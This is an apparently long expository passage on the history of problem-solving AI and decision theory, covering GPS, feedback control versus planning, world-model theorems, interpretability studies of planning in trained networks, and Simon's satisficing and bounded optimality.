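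The mismatches may be more informative because the designers did not build them in. Students working on logic often ignored the details of a rule briefly while considering whether it would be useful, then returned to the details immediately. The first version of GPS could not do this. The planning version could ignore details, but it filled them in only after completing its simplified solution. Laird and Rosenbloom write that no program in this family moved back and forth as easily as people did.

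Puzzles in which letters stand for digits produced another mismatch. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, the solver is given that D is 5. The last column then adds 5 and 5, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. A student who sees this has used a fact about addition rather than compared the present state with the goal. Newell and Simon found that many of the students' decisions were of this kind and had no natural place in the means-ends method.

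### What people had to supply

GPS was "general" in that someone who wanted it to work on a new kind of task could keep the program's core and write a new part for that task. Newell's guide divides the program into this core, which refers only to objects, operators, differences and goals in the abstract, and a separate part for each kind of task. In GPS-2-2, the core took up about 4,700 words of memory, the part for logic about 2,100, and the part for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle about 900.

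*GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (Ernst and Newell, 1969), based on work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, carried this further. Later versions of GPS applied one set of general methods to a variety of puzzles, which is good evidence that means-ends analysis works outside logic. However, people had prepared every task for the program, so the results do not show how much the general methods contributed in each case.

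Adding a task took considerable preparation. A programmer had to supply, among other things, the operators, the table of connections, routines for comparing objects, and the ranking of differences. A program could have worked out some of this itself. For example, it could have compared the two sides of the rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A", found the same letters in a different order, and inferred that the rule changes order. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought such a program would not be difficult to write. The ranking would have been harder to work out, and it changed somewhat from one subject to the next. For trigonometry, they moved a wrong connective above a wrong number of occurrences in the ranking.

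People also decided what counted as an object, and GPS could search only the version of a problem they gave it. Laird and Rosenbloom regard this as a central weakness, because much of the insight in solving a problem comes from seeing which features and actions matter. The DONALD puzzle, for example, becomes easier if the solver keeps track of the carries and of whether each digit is odd or even.

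### Goals that conflict, and detours

A poor ranking can make GPS undo its own work. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three pegs, illustrates this. In a simple version, a small disk starts on top of a large one on the left peg. The goal is to move both to the right peg, one at a time, without ever placing the large disk on the small one.

If the position of the small disk ranks first, means-ends analysis first moves the small disk to the right peg. It then tries to move the large disk there, but the small disk is in the way and has to move off again, which restores the difference that the first move removed. If the position of the large disk ranks first, the program first finds that the small disk prevents the large disk from moving to the right, so it moves the small disk to the middle peg. It then moves the large disk to the right peg, followed by the small one. The method and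 the available moves are the same in both cases, and only the ranking differs. A good ranking contains part of the solution because it determines in advance which goals to achieve first.

Some problems require moves that seem to lead away from the goal. In the usual version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. In the shortest solutions, only one missionary and one cannibal remain on the starting bank after five crossings. Someone must then bring the boat back. If one person returns alone, missionaries will be outnumbered on one of the banks. If two missionaries return, they undo the previous crossing. To make progress, one missionary and one cannibal must return together, which doubles the number of people on the starting bank.

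In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, a return trip increases the number of people who still have to cross. A program that measures its distance from the goal only by that number, and accepts only improvements, will never make the trip. GPS is somewhat more flexible because it may create a minor difference in order to remove a major one. This is enough if someone has found a ranking of differences that treats the setback as minor, but finding such a ranking is much of the difficulty of the puzzle.

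Newell noticed a related fault in how GPS organized its work. Each routine worked on its own goal without information about the larger situation, so it could keep adding subgoals to a hopeless attempt, which Laird and Rosenbloom describe as digging a deeper and deeper hole. Rejecting subgoals that are no easier than their parents prevents circles like the one in the logic problem, but a long series of slightly easier subgoals still passes that test, even if none of them is useful.

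### From GPS to STRIPS and Soar

The most durable part of GPS has been how it handles an operator that would help but cannot yet be applied. GPS selects the operator anyway and makes meeting the missing conditions its next goal. For example, someone in Pittsburgh who has to be in California first decides to fly, then gets a ticket and goes to the airport. Laird and Rosenbloom call this technique a staple of AI planning systems and give STRIPS, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971, as the classic example. They also credit the planning version of GPS as the first system to plan at several levels of detail. Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS took a similar approach in 1974.

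Newell himself moved away from a single fixed method. The protocols had convinced him and Simon that people hold much of their knowledge as separate rules, each of which applies whenever its conditions hold. "If a column adds 5 and 5, write 0 and carry 1" would be such a rule. A program made of such rules is called a production system. It keeps checking all its rules against the current situation, so no central procedure has to call a rule at the right moment.

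Soar, which Newell began developing with Laird and Rosenbloom in 1982, combines production systems with the states and operators of GPS. It still creates subgoals, but means-ends analysis is no longer the one method built into the program. In GPS, programmers had to choose the states and operators for each new problem. Newell also used Soar to study how a system could find suitable ones itself.

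## Feedback control and represented goals compared

A thermostat and the General Problem Solver (GPS) both act to reduce a difference between the present state and a goal. Described this way, they might seem to differ only in the range of states and goals they can handle. Other differences become apparent when machines built on each principle have to do the same task.

### Fetching a cup from another room

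Suppose a robot is in a study, a cup is on the kitchen table, and the door between the rooms is closed. One version of the robot works only by negative feedback. Its camera measures the gap between its hand and the cup, and its motors reduce that gap. The other version plans as the General Problem Solver (GPS) does. It stores a description of its goal state, "the cup is in the study", a list of facts about where things are now, and a list of actions with the conditions each one requires.

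| | Feedback controller | Planner with a represented goal |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A set point (no gap) and the strength of the correction | A wanted state, facts about the present state, and actions with their conditions |
| What it compares | Two positions that it senses now | Two descriptions in its memory |
| The cup is out of sight | It has no error to correct | It relies on the stored fact that the cup is in the kitchen |
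| Someone pushes the arm | It corrects the new gap at once | It continues with its plan unless something updates its facts |
| The door is closed | It presses against the door, even if it can detect the cup through it | It makes opening the door a subgoal |

The feedback controller does better when someone pushes the arm. Suppose the hand is 40 centimeters from the cup and the controller halves the gap at each step. After one step the gap is 20 centimeters. If a passer-by then knocks the arm back by 10, the gap becomes 30, and the next two steps reduce it to 15 and then 7.5. The controller needs no information about the passer-by. A planner that extends its arm by a planned 40 centimeters without looking would stop 10 centimeters short after the same push. It would then close its hand without grasping the cup, record that it was holding the cup, and return to the study without it.

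The planner does better at the door. The cup is in the wrong room, so the planner looks for an action that changes where things are and finds "carry". To carry the cup, the robot must hold it, which requires being in the kitchen, and getting there requires an open door. If the door opens toward the robot, the robot has to back away from the cup to open it. Like James's iron filings, a controller that only ever reduces its distance from the cup will never do that.

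The controller's difference is a number with a direction, which it multiplies by a constant to get the correction. The planner's difference is a type of mismatch, such as "wrong room". Multiplication can't turn that into an action, so the planner needs something like GPS's table of connections.

A feedback controller and a planner both store a description of a state that does not yet exist, but only the planner, such as the General Problem Solver (GPS), can break its goal into subgoals. The planner's disadvantage is that it may act on outdated information.

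A robot running this errand in a real house would need both the controller, to move its hand smoothly, and the planner, to decide to approach the door handle before the cup. Most researchers in the 1950s and 1960s nevertheless worked on only one of the two methods.

### The split between AI and cybernetics

These researchers no longer disputed that a machine could have a purpose. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the quarrel between mechanism and teleology from Descartes, around 1640, to 1945, and credits the 1943 paper on purpose with settling it. He thought AI had since added many examples but no new kind of argument. Intelligence was a separate question. A machine can demonstrate intelligence only by accomplishing harder and harder tasks, so intelligence presupposes purpose. The reverse does not hold, because animals plainly pursue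 ends despite strong limits on their intelligence.

According to Newell, the field divided over what a theory of intelligence should consist of. Cyberneticists described intelligent systems by continuous variables, such as voltage or position, and laws for how these change, while AI researchers described them by programs that manipulate symbols. Newell considered the two kinds of theory almost impossible to compare. Researchers who used continuous variables mostly studied learning and pattern recognition and took their ideas from neurophysiology, while those who wrote symbolic programs mostly studied problem solving and took their ideas from psychology.

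Both groups still attended the same conferences in the early 1960s. By about 1965 they had separated nearly completely, one into electrical engineering departments and the other into computer science departments. At its 1971 meeting in London, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

Newell describes himself as a partisan in this history and his dates as approximate. He overstates when he writes that cybernetics did not concern itself with problem solving at all, since Ashby had proposed a problem-solving machine in 1956. His main point still holds, because Ashby's machine searched by changing its wiring and had no descriptions of goals to break into parts.

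The name "artificial intelligence" helped to keep the new field separate from cybernetics. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) recalled inventing the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to follow Wiener nor to argue with him. McCarthy wrote this more than thirty years after he and three colleagues used the term in their 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. His recollection is good evidence that he knew cybernetics and disliked its method, but weaker evidence of what he may have absorbed from it.

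Funding and computing power probably mattered too. The Open University's *Conclusion*, part of its teaching material on symbolic AI and cybernetics, notes that cyberneticists mainly wanted to understand intelligence, whereas AI researchers promised working systems soon and had impressive early results. The two fields competed for the same research funds, and the computers of the time may have been too weak for the systems cyberneticists had in mind. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* describes a later reversal, in which Wiener's mixture of statistics, pattern recognition and control theory came to dominate research under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence".

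### Hierarchies of tests and set points

Some psychologists tried to combine the two approaches while the split was still under way. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a unit of behavior called the TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". In their example, a person hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the board, hammers if it sticks up, then tests again, and stops when it is flush. The loop is negative feedback with a yes-or-no test in place of a measured error.

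The operating part of a TOTE can contain smaller TOTEs. Hammering, for example, consists of one unit that lifts the hammer until it is up and another that brings it down until it strikes. Miller and his coauthors called such a hierarchy a Plan, and a person's stored knowledge the Image. They compared a Plan to a computer program because it controls the order in which operations happen. In the robot's errand, the top unit would test whether the cup is in the study, and the units inside it would test whether the door is open and whether the hand is around the cup.

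The TOTE describes a finished plan well, but it does not explain why this plan includes the test for the door. GPS could derive that from its table of connections. When Miller and his coauthors discussed how people find new Plans, they drew heavily on the programs of Newell, Shaw and Simon, so AI's influence on psychology is documented in this case.

William Powers, who held that purposive systems act to control what they sense, built his hierarchy from continuous loops. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), a higher loop never commands a muscle directly. Its output becomes the set point of the loop below it. With two levels, this gives

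r₁ = k₂(r₂ − p₂)

output = k₁(r₁ − p₁)

where each p is what a loop senses, each r is its set point, and each k is the strength of its correction. Let the upper loop sense the hand's position relative to the cup. The hand is at −40 centimeters and the set point r₂ is 0. If k₂ is 0.5 per second, the upper loop sets r₁, the wanted speed of the hand, to 20 centimeters per second. The lower loop compares that speed with the speed it senses and adjusts the force of the muscles. If someone grabs the arm, the speed falls and the lower loop pushes harder, although the upper loop has hardly changed its demand. Wiener's ship had a small hierarchy of this kind, with one loop setting the rudder's angle and another keeping the ship on course.

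Powers proposed nine levels of control, from the intensity of single sensations up to programs and principles. He thought that set points could come from memories of earlier perceptions, which would let a person look for a cup that is out of sight. The lower levels are defined exactly enough to simulate and compare with a person's movements, but the higher ones are much less exact. The program level would handle opening the door first. The theory needs something like GPS at that level but doesn't explain how it would work.

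### Shakey checks its plan

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute faced the same problem with a real robot, Shakey, which they built between 1966 and 1972. Shakey moved on wheels among several rooms and pushed large blocks. It had a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. Its planner, STRIPS, used GPS's way of handling unmet conditions to work out a sequence of actions from a stored list of facts. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the plan's execution.

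PLANEX kept a record of which facts had to hold at each point for the rest of the plan to work. Shakey had no arm, but the method is easy to apply to the cup. The record for the errand would look like this, with the end of the plan at the top.

| What to do next | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the goal is reached | The cup is in the study |
| Carry the cup to the study | The robot is in the kitchen and holds the cup; the door is open |
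| Grasp the cup | The robot and the cup are in the kitchen; the door is open |
| Go to the kitchen | The robot is in the study and the cup in the kitchen; the door is open |
| Open the door | The robot is in the study and the cup in the kitchen |

The supervising program reads down the table, stops at the first row whose facts all hold, and carries out that row's action. If the cup slips from the robot's hand, the row for carrying no longer applies but the row for grasping does, so the robot tries again. If someone has already opened the door, the robot skips that step. If someone shuts the door while the robot is in the kitchen, no row applies, and the planner has to make a new plan.

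This is feedback between descriptions, in which the robot compares stored facts with the plan's conditions and corrects its course of action, much as a controller corrects a position. It removes the blind planner's worst fault, provided that the sensors keep the facts up to date. If the cup slips and no sensor registers it, the robot still follows the table and tries to carry the cup home. Shakey's builders made such undetected changes less likely by giving it plain rooms with simple, clearly visible blocks, so its success is little evidence of how well the method would work in an ordinary kitchen.

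### Tortoises and soda cans

Other builders left out the descriptions. In Bristol in the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots he called tortoises. Each had two motors, one light sensor, one touch sensor and a circuit of two amplifying elements, which he compared to nerve cells. In the dark, the steering kept turning, so the light sensor swept around the room while the tortoise crept along. A moderate light drew the tortoise toward it, and a very bright one made it turn away. When it hit something, it alternately pushed and turned until it got free.

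A tortoise could also recharge itself, although nothing in its circuit represented a hutch or a battery. A bright lamp hung in the hutch, and with a full battery the tortoise turned away from it. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise, and it drove into the hutch and onto the charging contacts.

The tortoise shows that a machine without a represented goal can still search. When its sensor finds no light, it keeps moving and scanning until one comes into view. Similarly, a cup-fetching robot without any memory could wander until it saw a cup. It would eventually wander through an open door, but a closed door would stop it unless the pushing that frees it from obstacles happened to work the handle.

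Rodney Brooks of MIT turned this style of design into an argument against AI's usual method. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he objected that researchers who gave a program symbols for "chair" or "door" had already done the hard part themselves by picking out the few features of the world that mattered. Laird and Rosenbloom made a similar complaint about GPS. Brooks also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and sense well than to get from those animals to human reasoning. That is a reason to expect perception and movement to be hard, but it doesn't show that reasoning can do without descriptions.

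Brooks built robots in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. A lower layer might keep the robot from bumping into things while a higher one made it wander, and the higher layer could override the lower one's signals. Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, came close to performing the cup errand. It roamed the offices looking for soda cans. The arm began to reach when the robot had found a can and its wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers. The parts coordinated through their physical effects. The arm could detect that the wheels were still, so it did not need a message that the robot had arrived.

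According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behavior can arise without explicit representations. Connell's robot Herbert is evidence that fetching can arise this way. But nobody could ask Herbert to bring a cup from the kitchen today and a book from the study tomorrow, because Connell had built its one purpose into the connections between its parts.

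### The good regulator theorem

Ashby had meanwhile come to the opposite view about models. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match part for part. They wrote that engineers had until then treated making a model as optional.

Their measure of success was the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

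H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a system is equally often in state 1 and state 2, and that in both states response α produces outcome a and response β produces outcome b. A regulator that always uses α in state 2 but tosses a coin to choose between α and β in state 1 produces outcome a three-quarters of the time, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.81 bits. If it always uses α in state 1 as well, the entropy is zero. Choosing at random between two responses in a state never gives a lower entropy than always using the better one, and if both lead to the same outcome, the random choice adds needless complexity. The best and simplest regulator therefore has one fixed response for each state.

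Conant and Ashby counted this matching of responses to states as a model. In the example, however, the best regulator always responds with α, so its "model" contains no information about which state the system is in. Richens and colleagues make this objection and do not accept that following a fixed rule is meaningful evidence of having a model. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the original theorem assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state, which the robot in the study lacks.

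In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) rework the theorem for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. They show that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model, but the model may be trivial, and it depends on how the observer chooses to interpret the regulator's internal states. The new version applies more widely than the original, and gives even less reason to expect that a robot working in a house contains a map of it.

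### What competence at many goals requires

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by starting from an agent that can pursue many goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This definition is narrower than common usage. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

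Their agent receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal may consist of several subgoals in order, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it achieves each goal at least 90 percent as often as the best agent would. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

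|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, a sticky door might open on 70 percent of pushes. The agent must push it ten times and aim for either at most r openings or more than r, and its first move reveals which it has chosen. If r is 6, more than 6 openings is the likelier result, at about 65 percent. If r is 7, at most 7 is likelier, at about 62 percent. A perfect agent therefore changes its choice when r goes from 6 to 7. From that change alone, an observer can infer that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 percent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would shrink to between about 69.4 and 70.4 percent.

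Depth can make up for a high failure rate. When P is 0.7, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 gives an error of at most about 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9 gives a slightly smaller bound if it can handle a depth of 1,001. But even a fairly good agent may have learned nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even perfect behavior of that kind reveals nothing about the probabilities. One such agent is a hand that closes whenever something interrupts a beam. A thermostat, which has a single set point, does not meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem therefore does not apply to Grey Walter's tortoises or to Herbert. It contradicts Brooks only if he meant that an agent could become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its world works.

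They tested a simplified version of the method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The proof uses goals that people would not ordinarily give a robot, such as making a door open at most seven times in ten. Setting such a goal is close to asking how likely the door is to open, so an agent that succeeds at these goals must contain information about those probabilities. It is less clear that an agent good at ordinary tasks would succeed at them. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work as well.

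The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Neither version shows that an agent uses its model to plan. The agent receives its goal as an input, so the theorem assumes a represented goal and concludes that the agent must also have a model.

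### Plans inside trained networks

Whether an agent uses its knowledge to plan depends on its internal workings, which researchers can examine. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network was "model-free", meaning that it had learned by trial and error which moves brought reward, and its designers had given it no separate part for predicting the results of its moves.

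Bush and colleagues first looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone, so they were not just solving the puzzle themselves. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The agent's plans improved when the experimenters made it wait five moves before acting.

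A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. They then changed its internal activity to mark the short path as one it would never take and the long path as the one it would. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer of the network they changed, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes. These results are strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behavior in this game. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

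*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a network of the same design makes its plans. Certain parts of its memory, called path channels, each stand for a direction of movement, and high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. Learned connections extend a path one square at a time, and so contain part of a model of how moves change positions. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, after which another path can take over. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from one move to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

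This network has much of what the planner in the study needed. It marks the targets, works backward from them and abandons routes that fail, though nobody programmed these methods into it. But its goals are narrower than GPS's, because the targets are always in view and the agent always has to do the same thing with them.

Language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time, so they can be used to test for a goal that has not yet appeared in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Lindsey and colleagues found such a goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. In rhyming couplets, the model represented the rhyming word ahead of time as a goal for the line and used it to shape the words in between. When the researchers changed the planned word inside the model, the words leading up to it changed as well.

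*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains why it matters whether the representation of a later word affects the words before it. While processing "the capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would show that the representation causes the word, but the model is working backward from a goal only if the representation also causes it to write "is" first. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information about a later word that a probe can detect from information the model uses. Of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B moved the information to the line break and used it from there.

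## Bounded rationality and satisficing

GPS accepted the first solution it found. Before the program existed, Herbert Simon had argued that people often choose in much the same way. He was criticizing the "economic man" of economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economic man as an agent that has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can work out which option gives it the most utility (the value it places on an outcome). On this model, intelligence consists in maximizing utility. Simon doubted that any organism could do the calculations, so he looked for rules of choice that require less calculation. He used the term *bounded rationality* for choice by an agent with limited knowledge, time and computing power.

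### A good enough price for a house

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replaced the scale of utility with two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Psychologists called the boundary between them the *aspiration level*. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer that reaches the aspiration level.

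The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Suppose the seller starts at $19,000 and comes down by $1,000 after each refusal. Offers of $14,000, $16,500 and $17,500 arrive on successive days. The seller refuses the first two, because the level is $19,000 and then $18,000, and accepts the third, because the level has dropped to $17,000. The seller would have refused $17,500 on the first day.

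If an organism lowers its aspiration level when it fails to find a satisfactory option, some option will eventually be satisfactory. It can also respond to failure by looking for more options, and Simon called organisms persistent if they rely more on this than on lowering their level. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones. He reported this in a footnote, without counts, and called it "crude empiricism".

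Simon's model treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as both satisfactory, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon answered this objection by saying that the seller may never have both offers at once. If several offers arrive on the same day, his seller takes the highest.

Two-valued outcomes also help with goals that have no common measure. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige. A maximizer needs to know how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon's chooser only needs a minimum k for each value V, and accepts a job if

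Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

Looking for a satisfactory option instead of the best one can greatly shrink a search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100. He tried this on just two positions, so the result is little evidence of how well someone who searched this way would play.

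### A forager without a utility function

Simon's next paper on the subject, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), introduced the word "satisfice" for accepting an option that is good enough. It also asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be if the organism still had to survive. He imagined a creature that needs only food and lives on a network of branching paths, with food at a few randomly scattered branch points. It explores at random until it sees food and then goes straight to it. Four numbers determine its chances:

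- p, the share of branch points that have food
- d, the number of paths leading onward from each branch point
- v, the number of moves ahead that the creature can see
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving

Each move brings dᵛ new points into view, and the probability that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. The creature needs v moves to reach food once it has seen it, which leaves H − v moves for finding some. Its chance of surviving until the next meal is therefore

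P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ).

Simon assumed that one point in 10,000 has food, with d = 10, v = 3 and H − v = 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new points, and the chance that at least one of them has food is about 9.5 percent. Over 100 moves, the formula puts the risk of starving at about 1 in 22,000, which Simon rounded to 1 in 10,000.

| Creature | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|
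| Sees three moves ahead, 100 moves to find food | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Sees three moves ahead, 133 moves to find food | About 1 in 600,000 |
| Sees four moves ahead, 100 moves to find food | Less than 1 in 10⁴³ |
| Finds food only by stumbling on it, 100 moves | About 99 in 100 |

The creature never compares one meal with another, so it does not need a utility function. Simon argued that this remains true when the creature has several needs. With the numbers above, it takes between 10 and 11 moves on average to see food and three more to reach it, while its store lasts for 103. That leaves plenty of time to look for water in the same way whenever its store of water runs low, so it never has to decide how much water a meal is worth. If it had time to find food or water but not both, as might happen in a desert, it would need a rule for choosing between them.

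The blog Club Troppo reprinted a fictional version of the search in *a short story by herbert simon* (2020). Its hero, Hugo, lives among rooms connected by glass doors. When he is hungry, he looks through each of the four or five exits, and can see five or six rooms ahead. If he sees no table with food, he walks on and looks again, and he usually finds one within an hour or two.

The formula is optimistic largely because paths in the imagined world keep branching and never rejoin, so every move reveals a thousand places the creature has not seen. On a square grid, a creature that sees three steps in every direction sees only seven new squares with each step. With food on one square in 10,000, a hundred steps in a straight line would give it about a 7 percent chance of seeing any. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer simulation of the 1956 model, shows that both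 vision and fairly direct movement matter when resources are rare. A creature that wanders back over the same ground sees little that is new. Simon put the environment in his title because the minimum an organism needs to get by depends on where it lives.

### Maximizing with search costs

An economist can reply that the house seller is maximizing after all. Waiting for another offer costs time and money, and a seller who counts these costs should stop at some point. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and each further offer costs c dollars to wait for. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least t, where t is the price at which the average gain from one more offer just equals its cost:

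(20,000 − t)² / 20,000 = c

The seller's aspiration level, t, is $15,000 if waiting costs $1,250 and $18,000 if it costs $200. The seller with the higher waiting cost behaves exactly like Simon's, with the same aspiration level and stopping rule. On this view, the satisficer has found the best solution to a problem that includes the cost of searching.

Simon had anticipated the objection. He wrote that if an organism could measure its outcomes and the cost of finding alternatives in the same units, there would be an optimal degree of persistence, but "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". His appendix shows that even when waiting is free, a seller setting the best acceptance price for any day would have to know what price to expect from refusing every offer that day and acting optimally afterward. The best acceptance price equals that expected price, so the seller has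 to calculate backward from the last day.

If the seller receives one offer a day for five days, from the same range, he must take whatever comes on the fifth day, which is $15,000 on average. The acceptance price for the fourth day is therefore $15,000. Half of the fourth day's offers will beat that, with an average of $17,500, and in the other half of cases the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. The mean of the two, $16,250, is the acceptance price for the third day. The same step gives $16,953 for the second day and $17,417 for the first. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires knowing the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon's seller lacks this information, so he starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as he sees the offers.

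Strict maximizing also leads to a regress. Calculating the best stopping point takes time, so a strict maximizer ought to calculate how long to spend on that calculation, then how long to spend on the second one, and so on. The agent eventually has to stop without having worked out that it should. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* explains satisficing by the brain's limited capacity for processing information.

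Simon's reply succeeds as an account of how people choose, but it does not show that they choose well. When someone knows the odds, the calculation gives a better result than guessing at an aspiration level. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon accepted that a chooser whose aspirations keep adapting might in the long run end up where optimal search would have led. He cared that the chooser could get there with a feasible amount of calculation. He also complained in the lecture that respected economists had placed the study of actual decisions outside economics.

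### The best program for a limited machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian found a way to keep both maximizing and the limits. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they asked which program is best for a given machine, instead of which action is best in a given situation. Let L be the set of programs that machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that program l achieves on M in the class of environments E. The *bounded optimal* program is

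l* = the l in L for which V(l, M, E) is greatest.

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents," a 1995 paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, uses the example of a machine that sorts mail. Suppose the machine has one second for each letter. A careful program reads 99 percent of addresses correctly but takes two seconds, and a quick one reads 90 percent correctly in half a second. The quick program is better for this machine, but the careful one would be better if the machine ran twice as fast. The formal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later proposed places no such limit on computing.

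Bounded optimality stops the regress because the designer settles in advance how long the program should think. But the designer then needs to know which environments the machine will meet and how often, which is the kind of knowledge Simon's seller lacks. Finding the exact best program is also usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian defined a looser standard as well. A program meets it if it does at least as well as any rival once its own machine is sped up by a factor that stays the same however complex the environments become.

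Psychologists have applied a similar idea to people under the name *resource rationality*. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths define the best mental strategy as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to time and effort spent thinking. They use this definition to explain apparent errors. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number tend to stop too close to that number. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, stopping early can be the best strategy.

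A psychologist who chooses how heavily to penalize thinking after seeing the results can make almost any behavior look optimal. The claim that the behavior is optimal is convincing when an independent measurement sets the penalty, or when the same penalty predicts behavior in a new task.

### How the agent chooses and how an observer scores it

In bounded optimality, someone outside the agent does the maximizing. The agent may follow a simple rule that uses an aspiration level, and an observer may still find that no feasible rule does better. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) drew a related distinction for economists between how someone reaches a decision and how good the decision is.

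The five-day house sale illustrates this. The table gives the average price each of six sellers can expect. All of them accept any offer on the last day.

| Seller's rule | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| Take the first offer | $15,000 |
| Take the first offer of at least $12,000 | $15,998 |
| Take the first offer of at least $19,000 | $16,548 |
| Take the first offer of at least $15,000 | $17,344 |
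| Start at $19,000 and come down $1,000 a day | $17,531 |
| Use the optimal price for each day | $17,751 |

The seller who comes down by $1,000 a day uses no probabilities and gets almost 99 percent of the best possible average. An observer who compared only sale prices would have trouble telling this seller from the maximizer without seeing a great many sales. The rule still depends on a sensible starting point, as the results for $12,000 and $19,000 show.

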